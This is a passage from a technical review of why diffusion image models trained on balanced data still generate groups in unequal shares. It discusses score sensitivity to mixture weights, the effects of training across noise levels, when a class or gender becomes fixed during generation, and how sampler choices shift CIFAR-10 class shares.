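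The findings may conflict because Perera and Patel's setup favored their GAN. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN designed for limited data, on subsets of 300 to 10,000 faces. Their diffusion model was a reduced version of a standard design, and it produced poor images from the same subsets. Zhang and colleagues trained a full-sized diffusion model on enough data for it to work well. Perera and Patel's comparison can therefore help someone with only a few thousand faces choose between those two models, but it doesn't establish that GANs in general preserve proportions better than diffusion models.

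Zhang and colleagues also trained their model from three different random starts, and the share of each attribute generally settled at about the same value. Random differences between training runs therefore seem to matter little with 160,000 photographs. They could still matter with 1,000 or 10,000, and none of the three studies from 2023 reports repeated training on the same balanced subset. Large, evenly divided data does not guarantee balance either. Khilar estimates that the CIFAR-10 network alone, without the effect of the coarse sampler, has a class imbalance of roughly 10–15%, and notes that this is similar to the skews in the balanced-face studies.

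## What training teaches the network about proportions

Training may cause some of the skew that remains after the data is balanced. The training loss has no term for groups, so the network can learn their proportions only where its best guess depends on them, which is mostly at high noise.

### Where the score depends on the proportions

A dataset of single numbers shows why. Suppose the data form two normally distributed groups, each with standard deviation 1. A share w of the data is in a group centred at +μ, and the remaining 1 − w is in a group centred at −μ. Adding noise at level σ leaves the centres in place and increases each group's variance to s² = 1 + σ².

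For a noisy value x, the logarithm of the odds that it came from the group at +μ is

2μx/s² + log(w/(1 − w))

The first term depends on the position of x and the second on the proportions. Each group pulls x towards its own centre, and the score is the average of the two pulls, weighted by these odds:

score = [μ·tanh(μx/s² + ½ log(w/(1 − w))) − x]/s²

The proportions term is 0 for an even split (w = 0.50) and 0.16 for w = 0.54, a skew slightly larger than the 3.63 points that Hu and Pang found. With μ = 5, the position term for a clean value of x = 5 is 50, so the value certainly belongs to the right-hand group and an extra 0.16 makes no difference. At σ = 5, the position term for the same x is only 1.9, so 0.16 changes the odds noticeably.

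At the midpoint between the groups, the position term is zero and the two scores differ by 0.08μ/s². The table gives this difference at several noise levels, along with the difference in the best guess at the clean value. The last column gives the share of noisy values within s²/μ of the midpoint, where the difference in scores is at least about 42% of its midpoint value.

| Noise level σ | Difference in score at the midpoint | Difference in best guess at the midpoint | Noisy values near the midpoint |
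|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.00007% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.38 | 49% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 93% |

The scores differ most at σ = 0, but almost no data lie in the band where they differ. A dataset of 160,000 clean values would have about 0.1 values there on average. At σ = 5 the difference at the midpoint is much smaller, but half the data lie close enough to the midpoint for it to show. Averaged over the data, the squared difference between the scores is about a thousand times larger at σ = 5 than at σ = 0.

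At very high noise, the best guess approaches the dataset's mean, which is 0 for the even split and 0.4 for the 54% share. At that noise level, the network learns the proportions much as it would learn an average.

Even at the most informative noise levels, the proportions a network learns have little effect on its loss. At σ = 5, a perfect network's squared error averages about 11.6, because the noise often hides which group a value came from. Learning 54% instead of 50% raises that average by about 0.05, or 0.4%. In a batch of a few hundred examples, chance moves the average error by several times as much, so a developer watching the loss would not notice the four-point skew.

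### Blindness to proportions

In *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching*, Zhang, Barber and colleagues (2022) studied this weakness in methods that fit a model by matching the score of clean data. They credit the two-group example to Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020). Their measure is the Fisher divergence, which is half the squared difference between two distributions' scores, averaged over data from one of them.

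In their version of the example, also with μ = 5, one distribution has 20% of its data in the left-hand group and the other has 80%. The two scores differ by 6 at the midpoint, yet the Fisher divergence is only about 0.00001. When they fixed one distribution's share at 20% and varied the other's, the plotted divergence stayed at zero. Minimising this divergence therefore does almost nothing to favour the correct share, a problem the researchers call blindness.

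Zhang, Barber and colleagues proved that the problem can be numerical or absolute, depending on whether the data occupy one connected region. If they do, a divergence of exactly zero means that the two distributions are identical. Normal distributions meet this condition because their tails never end, so in principle the clean score determines w, but a realistic dataset has too few points between the groups to reveal it. If the groups occupy separate regions, the divergence is exactly zero whatever their shares, so even unlimited data would not reveal w.

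To fix this, they mixed the data with a broad normal distribution that fills the gap, fitted a model to the mixture and then subtracted the added part. They tested the method on four well-separated groups with shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, fell from 3.52 to 0.17.

The noise in a diffusion model also fills the gap between groups, but a test in the same paper seems at first to count against it. Zhang, Barber and colleagues added noise to two-group data and reduced it gradually during training. The model found the correct share while the noise was strong and lost it as the noise approached zero. (The published settings contain an error: the stated rate and number of steps would reduce the noise from 3.0 to about 1.1, not to below 0.001 as the paper reports.)

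This model had to describe the data with a single function that did not take the noise level as an input. Once the noise was weak, nothing in the loss constrained the share. A diffusion network receives the noise level σ along with the noisy image, so it can keep what it learned at high noise while it learns the low levels. The sampler uses the high-noise scores first, and most values are already on one side or the other by the time it reaches the levels where the score is insensitive to proportions.

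### How diffusion models can still learn the shares

Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, turned this explanation into mathematics in July 2026. They define a diffusion score sensitivity index, which relates an error in the share to the resulting loss. Write w* for the true share and w for a wrong one. The loss is the squared difference between the two scores, averaged over the data and over all noise levels, and the index is

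L(w*) = the smallest value, over all w, of loss/(w − w*)²

It follows that (w − w*)² is at most loss/L. A small loss guarantees an accurate share when L is large, but when L is near zero, the share can be badly wrong even if the loss is very small.

For normally distributed groups, Dennehy and colleagues proved that L cannot fall to zero under certain conditions. There must be two groups, both with variance 1 in every direction, though the data can have any number of dimensions. The noise must follow a linear schedule, in which its rate of increase rises steadily from zero to a final rate β₁, and the wrong shares under consideration must lie between a and 1 − a. Then

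L > (1 − Φ(d√α₁)) · (√(k² + 16) − k) · exp(−(k² + k)/4) / (7β₁w*(1 − w*))

where k = |log((1 − a)/a)| + |log((1 − w*)/w*)|. Here d is the distance between the centres, α₁ is the fraction of the original signal's variance that survives at the highest noise level, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number of dimensions does not appear because only the position along the line between the centres affects which group is more likely.

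The first factor depends on d√α₁, the distance that remains between the groups at the highest noise level. If the groups are still far apart there, the factor is close to zero and the guarantee disappears, so the schedule must add enough noise to merge them.

The proved bound is far below the values that Dennehy and colleagues computed. For an even split with d = 10, a = 0.1 and their usual β₁ of 20, the formula gives about 0.0055. Their numerical estimates for d = 9 never fall below 0.37 according to the text, or 0.27 according to a chart caption. With these estimates, the squared error in the share is at most 2.7 or 3.7 times the loss, respectively. The proof also weights all noise levels equally, whereas their numerical work uses the more common weighting, which reduces the influence of low noise.

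Even with the better numerical value, the theorem guarantees little for images. To keep a share within 3.63 points of 50%, the loss would have to stay below 0.37 × 0.0363², or about 0.0005. Under the usual weighting, this loss is the network's avoidable squared error in predicting the noise, summed over every number in the image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, each with a noise variance of 1, so the avoidable error would have to stay below about four parts in a hundred million of the total noise variance. An image network is very unlikely to be that accurate. Most of its errors are probably unrelated to group shares, so the outputs can still be well balanced, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

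A more general theorem in the same paper covers any two groups, of any shape. It compares how well an analyst could estimate w from an imprecise measurement of the score at zero noise, where the score hardly changes with w, and at an intermediate noise level, where it changes clearly. With the best possible method, the worst-case mean squared error from the zero-noise score is at least twice that from the intermediate-noise score. The theorem assumes the difference in sensitivity that leads to this gap, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. Dennehy and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check it computationally.

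The noisy score is more informative about w than the clean score, even though adding noise to data cannot create information. The clean data already contains the information, since anyone could count the members of each group, but it is hard to extract from the clean score because a score describes only local slopes. Noise makes the groups overlap, and the slopes between them then depend on how large each group is.

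### Tests with digits and altered noise schedules

The paper's computer experiments support this mechanism. Langevin sampling, an older method, follows only the score of the clean data and adds fresh noise at each step. It got the relative sizes of two well-separated groups wrong even after a very long run. Diffusion sampling reproduced the sizes, both with the exact score and with a trained network. For shares of 80% and 90% in 10 dimensions, the loss on clean data fell quickly towards zero as the groups moved apart, while the loss across all noise levels stayed substantial.

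Dennehy and colleagues then looked for conditions that make the shares inaccurate. They used the exact score of a mixture with a 60% group, so there was no training error, and gave the sampler only 100 steps. They changed the noise schedule so that the sampler took fewer of those steps at the noise levels where the score depends on w. This lowered the sensitivity index, and as the index fell, the generated shares became more biased and more variable. The centres and spreads of the groups remained accurate.

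The same thing happened when Dennehy and colleagues trained diffusion models on handwritten ones and eights from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. They first compressed each image to 12 numbers, and 40% of the training images were ones. With the ordinary linear schedule, the relative error in the generated share of ones was 1%, or 0.4 percentage points. Chance would usually produce a larger error with fewer than about 15,000 images, so this result is compatible with perfect proportions. A schedule that cut the sensitivity index to a tenth raised the relative error to 31%, or about 12 percentage points, although the digits looked about as good as before.

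The experiment changed the schedule only for sampling and kept the same trained network, so the error came from steps that were too coarse in the range that matters for proportions. It did not test training on such a schedule. A network trained on few examples in that range may well learn the proportions less accurately, but that is a separate effect.

The digit experiment is also the paper's only evidence about proportions in trained image models. Ones and eights are an easy pair because they differ in shape across the whole picture, and 12 numbers are much easier to model than thousands of pixels. Men's and women's faces differ in subtler ways, and the theory gives no sensitivity index for them because computing one requires the true score, which is unknown for photographs. For the digits, Dennehy and colleagues approximated the score by training a separate network for each of 31 shares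 between 20% and 80%.

### Correct samples from incorrect energies

OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato argue in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (January 2026) that score-matching methods do not reliably recover the shares of separate groups. Their networks train across the whole range of noise levels, as diffusion models do, so averaging the loss over those levels does not remove the problem they describe.

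The disagreement is smaller than it appears, because OuYang and colleagues study energies. An energy-based model assigns each input an energy, a number that is lower for more probable inputs. The slope of the energy gives the score. Each group lies in a valley of low energy, and estimating the proportions of two groups from the energies requires knowing how deep one valley is relative to the other. At low noise, the loss determines the slopes inside each valley but barely constrains the valleys' relative depth, because hardly any data lie between the valleys. Better training at high noise does not correct this, because the network's energies at different noise levels need not be consistent with each other.

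A sampler that starts from pure noise divides the values between the groups while the groups still overlap. At low noise, it only moves each value towards the centre of the group it is already in. This process does not depend on the relative depths of the low-noise energy valleys, so the samples can have the right proportions even when those depths correspond to the wrong proportions.

Experiments on mixtures of 40 groups support this reading. OuYang and colleagues compared ordinary score training with a version that adds a classification task, in which the model must identify which noise level a noisy value came from. This task connects the depths of the valleys at low noise with the merged groups at high noise, where the proportions are easier to learn. They used the classification loss to measure how consistent the energies were, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between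 generated and real data, to measure sample quality. Lower values are better for both.

| Dimensions | Classification loss: score only | Classification loss: with added task | MMD × 100: score only | MMD × 100: with added task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.19 | 4.41 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 85.07 | 4.04 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 128 | 383.53 | 4.40 | 1.99 | 3.54 |

With score training alone, the energies became much less consistent as the number of dimensions grew, but the samples stayed good. In 128 dimensions, the samples were somewhat better than those from the model with the added task. MMD does not count the members of each group, but large errors in the groups' shares would tend to increase it.

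The weakness matters for uses that rely on the energies. In small-scale tests, OuYang and colleagues combined two trained models into one, and the combination kept the proportions of different regions better if the models had trained with the classification task. They also tried adding a loss on how quickly the probability of a value changes with the noise level, but it has the same weakness, because that rate is also nearly independent of the groups' shares when the groups are far apart. The paper is not evidence that the proportions will be wrong when a model is only used to generate images from pure noise.

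### Equal groups that the network learns at different speeds

So far, the two groups have differed only in size and position, but real groups also differ in how varied their members are. Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, examined how this affects the order in which a diffusion model learns the groups. The disparities that motivated their work include the skewed outputs Perera and Patel found in models trained on balanced faces.

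The theory uses a random-features model, a simple network whose first layer of random connections stays fixed while training adjusts only the second. This makes it possible to calculate how training proceeds. The data consist of normally distributed groups in many dimensions, each with its own centre, variance and share of the total. Some of the calculations use heuristic methods from statistical physics and are backed by simulations rather than complete proofs.

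In this model, training at first improves the network's guesses for new examples of a group. Later, the network increasingly memorises its training examples, and its guesses for new ones get worse. For each group, Nicoletti and colleagues measured when the error on new examples is lowest and when it has risen back to its value before training.

Variance had the largest effect on when the network learned a group and when it memorised it, and both happened sooner for groups with high variance. One reason is that the score of a tightly clustered group changes steeply over a short distance, while the score of a widely spread group is smoother and easier to fit. The position of a group's centre mattered less, but groups closer to the origin were ahead of more distant ones. Two groups of equal size can therefore be at different stages of learning at the same point in training.

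Group size affected the order of learning less than variance did, but if the high-variance group was scarce enough, the network learned the low-variance group first. Scarcity delayed learning but sped up memorisation, because a network can memorise a few examples sooner than many. Group sizes that make the network learn both groups at the same time therefore widen the gap between when it memorises them, so no choice of sizes removes both gaps.

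This complicates early stopping, the common practice of ending training before the network memorises its data. There may be no single stopping point that suits every group. Stopping early may leave the low-variance group poorly learned, while training longer may lead the model to reproduce examples from the high-variance group. In the theory, a large difference in variance also shortened the time between when learning starts and when memorisation starts across the whole dataset.

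Nicoletti and colleagues also derived that the noise level at which a group becomes distinguishable is roughly proportional to the square root of the group's share of the data. A group with 1% of the data would become distinguishable at about one-seventh of the noise level of an otherwise similar group with 50%. Moderate imbalances make little difference when the data have very many dimensions. Two groups of equal size whose centres are equally distinct become distinguishable at the same noise level.

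To test the learning order on images, the researchers used Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. They paired sneakers, the class with the lowest pixel variance, with each of the other nine classes. For every pair, they trained standard diffusion models on 8,000 pictures, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were sneakers. They saved each model at 32 points during training and generated 500 images from each saved version. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

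The classes with more variance generally reached the memorisation threshold earlier than sneakers, and the gap tended to grow with the variance. Increasing the other class's share usually reduced the gap, as the theory predicts. The simple model reproduced these trends, but not the size of the gaps, using only the average, variance and similarity of the real classes.

The Fashion-MNIST results measure memorisation, not how often each class appears in the output. A model can draw one group badly and still draw it half the time, and it can memorise one group first without producing it more often. Uneven memorisation could skew the groups' shares of the output, but only if the model also reproduced the memorised images too often. The theory makes it plausible that a model would learn groups unequally from balanced faces, but it does not predict which sex or race the model will overproduce. It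 is also a reason to count the groups at several points in training, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues did for CelebA, since a skew at one point may be temporary.

### Good detail at the expense of high noise

The network learns every noise level with the same connections, so getting better at one level can make it worse at another. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025) found this trade-off in *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models* and named it the see-saw effect. As their networks got better at low noise, where fine detail takes shape, they got worse at high noise, where the proportions are easiest to learn.

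The clearest evidence comes from two equally large, normally distributed groups in many dimensions, for which the exact score is known. Zhang, Liao and colleagues trained simple networks of increasing width on this data and measured their errors near each end of the noise range. Wider networks had larger errors at the highest noise level. When the researchers trained the same networks only at that level, the errors did not grow with width. The wider networks could therefore learn the high-noise score, but training at low noise at the same time interfered.

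This is surprising because prediction at high noise looks easy. Most diffusion networks predict the noise in an image, and at the highest level the image is nearly all noise, so a network that returns its input is almost right. But the information about proportions is in the small difference between that answer and the correct one. The guess at the clean image is the noisy image minus σ times the predicted noise, so any error in the prediction is also multiplied by σ. In the example with μ = 5, an error of 0.005 in the predicted noise at σ = 80 moves the guess by 0.4, as much as a change from a 50% share to a 54% share would. An error at one noise level would have little effect on the final proportions, but errors in the same direction across many high noise levels would add up.

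Zhang, Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Larger networks had a lower loss at low noise and a higher loss at high noise. More training images reduced the loss at both noise levels, but the larger networks remained slightly worse at high noise. The researchers used the training loss because the true score of photographs is unknown. This loss compares the network with the ideal guess for the training images, not the ideal guess for the true distribution. A higher loss at high noise still suggests that the network is less accurate, because the two ideal guesses should hardly differ there.

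In the experiments with two normal groups, training separate networks for high and low noise largely removed the errors at high noise. So did adding a skip connection, which passes the noisy input directly to the output so that the network needs to learn only the remainder. Both results support the explanation that the noise levels compete for the same network.

The study measured whether generated samples cluster too tightly, but did not count how many fell into each group, so the link to proportions is an inference. It is a reasonable one because the errors arise at the noise levels where the score depends most on group shares. If the link holds, it would explain how a model could produce sharp, convincing faces and still get the balance slightly wrong. A direct test would be to train two systems on the same balanced faces, one with a single network for all noise levels and the other with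 separate networks for high and low noise, then count the groups in the images from each.

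## When during generation an image's group is decided

An error in the score can change an image's group only before that group is decided, so knowing when groups are decided narrows down which errors can unbalance the outputs. Khilar measured this timing on CIFAR-10. All ten classes in CIFAR-10 have the same number of images, so apart from counting errors, any lasting difference between the classes' output shares must come from the network or the sampler.

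### The restart experiment

Khilar used EDM, the unconditional CIFAR-10 model that Karras and colleagues published, with a stochastic sampler of 256 steps. Khilar generated 320 images and saved each unfinished image at 12 noise levels, from σ = 7.9 down to 0.1, then restarted generation 12 times from every saved image, with different random noise each time. An independent classifier labelled the 46,080 results.

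If 11 of the 12 restarts produce a horse, the unfinished image will almost certainly become a horse. If they produce a mixture of horses, deer and dogs, the class is still undecided. Khilar treats the class as decided once at least 11 of the 12 restarts match the class of the original run, provided the same holds at every lower noise level.

The experiment needs a stochastic sampler, because a deterministic one would give the same image in all 12 restarts. The noise level still matters with a deterministic sampler, since an error in the score can push an image into another class only while the image is near the boundary between the two classes.

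For a perfect model, the share of restarts that end as horses equals the probability that a real image with the same noise level and noisy appearance was a horse. Khilar compared these shares with the probabilities from a second classifier, trained on noisy images, and found that they agreed well on average at every noise level. When an image's class is decided therefore depends mainly on how much noise it takes to hide that class, which is a property of the data.

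*Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (2024) had analysed a simpler version of the experiment, with two normally distributed groups. It computes the probability that two copies of an unfinished sample end up in the same group when both are run to the end. When the data has very many dimensions, this probability changes abruptly at one noise level. The change in Khilar's images was more gradual.

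### Coarse decisions come first

Images were settled as vehicles or animals below a median noise level of σ = 2.4, and as their exact class below a median of 1.1. Pixel values in these images have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the noise at σ = 2.4 is nearly five times as strong as the image.

Khilar also measured when pairs of classes become distinct. For cats and dogs, for example, Khilar took the runs that ended as either animal, kept only the restarts that also ended as either, and calculated the share of those that switched from one to the other. The table gives the median noise level below which this share stays under a threshold.

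| Share that switched | Vehicle and animal | Two vehicles | Two animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.16 | 1.61 | 0.87 |
| Under 10% | 3.15 | 2.60 | 1.52 |
| Under 20% | 5.29 | 4.01 | 3.02 |

The order is the same at every threshold, but the decision levels more than double between the strictest and the loosest. Adjacent noise levels among the 12 differ by a factor of about 1.5. The finding that coarse decisions happen at roughly twice the noise level of fine ones is therefore more reliable than the exact values of 2.4 and 1.1.

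*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) gives a mathematical reason for this order. For data made up of separate groups, it proves bounds on how much noise one can add to a member of one group before denoising starts to return members of other groups. For normally distributed groups, this noise level grows roughly in proportion to the distance between the groups' centres. A truck and a frog differ in most of their pixels, so turning one into the other takes more noise than turning a cat into a dog.

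Simple image statistics largely predict the order in which pairs of classes separate on CIFAR-10. Khilar calculated the distance between each pair of classes from their average images and the variation of their pixels. These distances correlated at 0.89 with the noise levels at which a classifier's scores for the two classes separate. Measuring those noise levels takes less computation than using restarts and ranks the pairs in nearly the same order, although the absolute values depend on the scale used for the scores.

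Even classes of equal size can be decided at different times during generation. Handke and Koulischer (2025), in *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models*, estimated how quickly uncertainty about an image's class falls as the image is generated. In DDPM, this uncertainty fell fastest at intermediate noise levels and hardly at all at the end, but the timing varied considerably between the CIFAR-10 classes.

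### Where the imbalance appears

To see when EDM's class imbalance arises, Khilar applied the classifier for noisy images throughout generation. The imbalance became visible between σ = 2.4 and σ = 1.6, while vehicles and animals were separating. Khilar cautions that it may start earlier. The classifier's accuracy is 64% at σ = 1, 49% at σ = 2 and 34% at σ = 4, so it could easily miss a small skew at high noise. This caution is justified because the network learns proportions mainly at noise levels where the groups still overlap.

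A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that a skew need not arise at a single stage of generation. Khilar trained small networks on balanced pairs of handwritten digits and stopped training early, while they still generated one digit too often. During sampling, Khilar replaced each network's movement along the line between the two digits with the movement calculated from the data. For threes and eights, making this replacement at all noise levels cut the surplus of threes from 10.1 percentage points to 3.0. Making it only at high, intermediate or low noise levels left surpluses of 9.8, 7.7 and 7.3 points, respectively.

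These figures varied by two to three points between training runs, so they don't establish which range mattered most, but no single range accounted for most of the surplus. The networks were badly undertrained, and a well-trained model may make fewer errors at low noise.

### Giving the data the model's proportions

A model with unequal class shares might also generate the classes themselves inaccurately. For example, some of its cats might look so much like dogs that they are counted as dogs. To separate the two kinds of error, Khilar changed the class proportions in the real data and left the model unchanged.

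The test uses the classifier's scores for two classes, such as cat and dog, on many noisy images. At high noise the scores form a single hump, because every image looks equally ambiguous. As the noise falls, a second hump appears. If cats are more common, the first hump usually drifts towards the cat scores and the second, made up of dogs, appears later. For each pair of classes whose scores split, Khilar recorded the noise level at which the second hump appeared and how lopsided the split was.

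Across the pairs, the correlation between the model's lopsidedness and that of the real images was initially only 0.11. Khilar then weighted the real images so that each class had the same share as in the model's output. For example, if automobiles make up 13% of the output instead of 10%, each real automobile counts 1.3 times.

The reweighted data reproduced the model's behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.974, compared with 0.981 between two random halves of the real data. The differences in the noise levels at which the pairs split also shrank to the size expected from chance.

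The correlation of 0.974 is weaker evidence than it looks. Khilar deliberately distorted the real data by giving more weight to typical-looking members of each class, without changing the class shares. The lopsidedness barely changed until the distortion was large, but even a slight distortion moved the noise level of the split by 18%. The error remaining after reweighting is small by this more sensitive measure too, with EDM's pairs splitting at noise levels about 11% higher than the data's (95% interval, 1% to 23%).

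Wrong proportions are therefore nearly EDM's only error in how it separates the classes. Two tests in the opposite direction, one with equal class labels and the other with a corrected sampler, also made the model's outputs agree with the data. However, the method can't detect errors that don't affect the class, such as drawing only brown horses.

### A larger skew in an older model

Khilar ran the same tests on the original 2020 DDPM model. The table compares its class shares with EDM's, with the same 256-step sampler and independent classifier for both. Equal shares would be 10% each.

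| Class | EDM, 3,500 images | DDPM, 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 9.9% | 8.5% |
| Automobile | 13.0% | 9.8% |
| Bird | 8.2% | 7.1% |
| Cat | 8.9% | 14.2% |
| Deer | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Dog | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Frog | 10.0% | 18.6% |
| Horse | 11.3% | 9.1% |
| Ship | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| Truck | 11.9% | 12.1% |

The standard error of a 10% share is about half a percentage point here, so chance cannot explain DDPM's surplus of frogs. Both models produced too few birds and deer and too many trucks. But EDM produced too few cats and the correct share of frogs, while DDPM produced too many cats and nearly double the correct share of frogs. Models trained on the same balanced data can therefore overrepresent different groups, as the studies of balanced faces also found.

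The classes that EDM overproduced tended to have more variation in their pixels. The correlation was 0.5, which is unremarkable for only ten classes.

DDPM also separated its classes about 20% too late. Its pairs split at 0.80 times the noise level of the reweighted data (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93). Reweighting the data explained how lopsided the splits were, with a correlation of 0.985, but not when they happened. Khilar suggests that DDPM's classes are broader and overlap more than they should, which correcting the proportions alone would not fix.

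Some of DDPM's skew may come from how it was sampled. Khilar used a conversion to run DDPM with EDM's noise levels and did not test it with a finer sampler, even though the coarse sampler had increased EDM's imbalance.

### From object classes to sensitive attributes

Results on CIFAR-10 are good evidence that a network can learn what equally common groups look like and still generate them in unequal numbers, but they are weaker evidence of the noise level at which a generated face becomes a man's or a woman's. Men's and women's faces have the same basic layout, which should make them harder to tell apart under noise than a truck and a frog. But portraits vary less in background and pose than CIFAR-10 images do, which makes a given difference easier to detect. A face also has a sex, an age and a skin colour, and each may become fixed at a different noise level.

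Li and Chen directly tested when gender is decided in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They generated 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, added noise to the finished images and denoised them again. After 80 steps of added noise, more than 80% of the new portraits showed the same gender as the originals, according to CLIP. After 84 steps, only about half did, as expected if the noise had erased the gender and the model had drawn men and women equally often. Gender can therefore have its own narrow decision window, at least for this prompt and model.

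The timing differs considerably between models. In *Strike a POSE*, Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) prompted four text-to-image models for a man or a woman in each of 20 occupations. They recorded when the requested gender became recognisable in 90% of the network's predictions of the finished image. In a second test, they switched the gender in the prompt partway through generation.

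| Model | Gender recognisable after | Prompt switched after | Images showing the second gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 26% of steps | 40% of steps | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 21% | 36% | 81% |
| FLUX.1 | 11% | 21% | 50% |
| PixArt-Σ | 35% | 40% | 100% |

In FLUX.1, the first gender remained in about half the images when the prompt was switched after a fifth of the steps. In PixArt-Σ, the new prompt always replaced the first gender, even though it was usually recognisable before the switch, so an attribute can still change after it becomes visible. The switch points are given as percentages of steps, which do not translate into values of σ because the models spread their steps differently over the noise levels. The prompts also named the gender, whereas imbalances arise when the prompt leaves it open.

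Other studies disagree about which attributes form first. *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (2025) links gender, age and pose in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to the earliest, noisiest steps, and glasses and colours to later ones. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) reports that age and beards formed within the first three steps and gender at the seventh, but it tracked only four images. *LightFair* (2025) argues instead that features specific to an attribute appear late, and therefore uses its fairer text encoder only in the later steps.

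Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. *LightFair* bases its argument on fine visual detail, which appears late, but a face's gender may be settled before its details are visible. The restart and switching tests are better evidence of when gender is settled because they measure whether the outcome can still change. Their results also allow for late intervention in some models, such as PixArt-Σ.

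It is harder to say when an image's age group is decided, because age has no natural dividing line. Li and Chen note that their theorems do not cover features that vary continuously. A child and an old man may become distinct at high noise, but a small change much later could still move a face from 38 to 42, across a cutoff at 40. Chakraborty and colleagues found evidence of such late changes. When they made the early steps follow the average of the predictions for a man and a woman, differences in posture and activity shrank by 79–97%, but the age difference by only 29–40%.

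For race, the most direct evidence comes from changing where generation starts. In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) skipped the earliest part of the process, before the sampler begins to separate different kinds of image, and started from random noise adjusted for the later start. This made generated celebrity faces more racially diverse when the sampler took few steps.

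## How the sampler changes the proportions

Each group's share of the outputs depends on the sampler as well as the trained network. The sampler determines which noise levels the process visits, how it moves between them, how much fresh noise it adds and how strongly it steers towards the prompt. Changing any of these settings can move some images from one group to another. Researchers measure the effect by keeping the same network, changing the sampler and recounting the images in each group.

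### How an image can end up in another group

The network's prediction would change during each step, but the sampler does not recompute it until the step ends. Euler's method, the simplest scheme, leaves the resulting error uncorrected. Heun's method evaluates the network again at the end of the step and averages the two directions. This doubles the number of network evaluations, but the total error shrinks with the square of the step size instead of in proportion to it.

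The dataset of single numbers from the first section shows how long steps change the proportions. Suppose 90% of the data are +1 and 10% are −1. The ideal guess is then tanh(x/σ² + 1.10), where 1.10 is half the logarithm of the 9-to-1 odds. With many small deterministic steps from σ = 80, about 90% of runs end on the positive side. With three Euler steps, through σ = 2 and σ = 0.5 to zero, about 95% do. With two steps, through σ = 2 alone, 99.5% do. At high noise, every guess is close to the dataset's mean of 0.8, so a long step moves many runs that would have ended at −1 too far in the positive direction. With a 50–50 split, the same coarse steps preserve the proportions, because the two groups are mirror images and their errors cancel. Real groups also differ in how varied their members are, so their errors may not cancel even when the split is equal.

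Fresh noise, by contrast, can push an unfinished image across the boundary between two groups. With an exact score, this does not change the groups' shares. If 900 of 1,000 unfinished images are heading for one group and 100 for the other, and fresh noise makes 20 of the 900 switch, then on average 20 of the 100 also switch, which makes an image from the smaller group nine times as likely to switch. This balance depends on an accurate score and on steps small enough for the score to undo the added noise.

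Without fresh noise, most images never switch from one class to the other. Khilar followed deterministic runs of small networks trained on pairs of digits. In at least three quarters of the runs, the network's prediction stayed on the same side of the boundary between the two digits from the first step.

### Balanced classes with different samplers

The most direct comparison on balanced data uses EDM, the CIFAR-10 network whose class shares the previous section described. Khilar ran it with a stochastic version of Euler's method at three step counts, and with EDM's standard sampler, which is deterministic and uses Heun's method. The table gives Khilar's measure of imbalance, the average absolute log ratio, and the value expected from chance alone. The last column estimates the real imbalance by subtracting the square of the chance value from the square of the measured value and taking the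 square root, because chance and real imbalance add up roughly as squares.

| Sampler | Images | Measured imbalance | Chance alone | Imbalance without chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, 256 steps | 2,000 | 0.171 | 0.054 | 0.16 |
| Stochastic, 512 steps | 1,500 | 0.132 | 0.063 | 0.12 |
| Stochastic, 1,024 steps | 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.076 | 0.11 |
| Deterministic, 18 steps | 10,000 | 0.095 | 0.024 | 0.09 |

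The corrected figures support a smaller effect than Khilar's conclusion that the 256-step sampler "roughly doubles" the network's own imbalance. The imbalance with 256 steps is 1.4 times that with 512 or 1,024 steps, and 1.8 times that of the standard sampler. Other runs of the 256-step sampler used less precise arithmetic, but Khilar finds that the precision makes no difference, so these runs count as repeats. Their imbalance was 0.12 to 0.15 on 2,500 to 3,500 images. Corrected for chance, it was 0.11 to 0.14, which is 1.2 to 1.6 times the standard sampler's.

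It is also uncertain whether taking more steps with the stochastic sampler reduces imbalance. Imbalance fell from 0.171 to 0.132, but each figure for this sampler has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03, so the drop could be due to chance.

The shares of individual classes give clearer evidence that the sampler matters. With 256 stochastic steps, trucks made up 11.9% of the images, compared with 9.6% for the standard sampler, a difference of nearly three standard errors. The truck share fell to 11.1% with 512 steps and 9.9% with 1,024, as one would expect if coarse steps had caused the surplus. More steps did not bring the two samplers into agreement on automobiles, whose share was 13.1% with 256 steps and 13.6% with 1,024, but only 10.9% with the standard sampler.

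The number of steps is a poor predictor of how well a sampler preserves the shares. In the previous section, the median class decisions fell between σ = 2.4 and σ = 1.1. The 256-step sampler takes about 25 steps to cross that range. The standard sampler crosses it in about two, going from 3.3 to 1.9 and then to 1.1, yet it had the lowest imbalance. But unlike the stochastic sampler, it adds no fresh noise, uses Heun's method and continues to a lower final noise level, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

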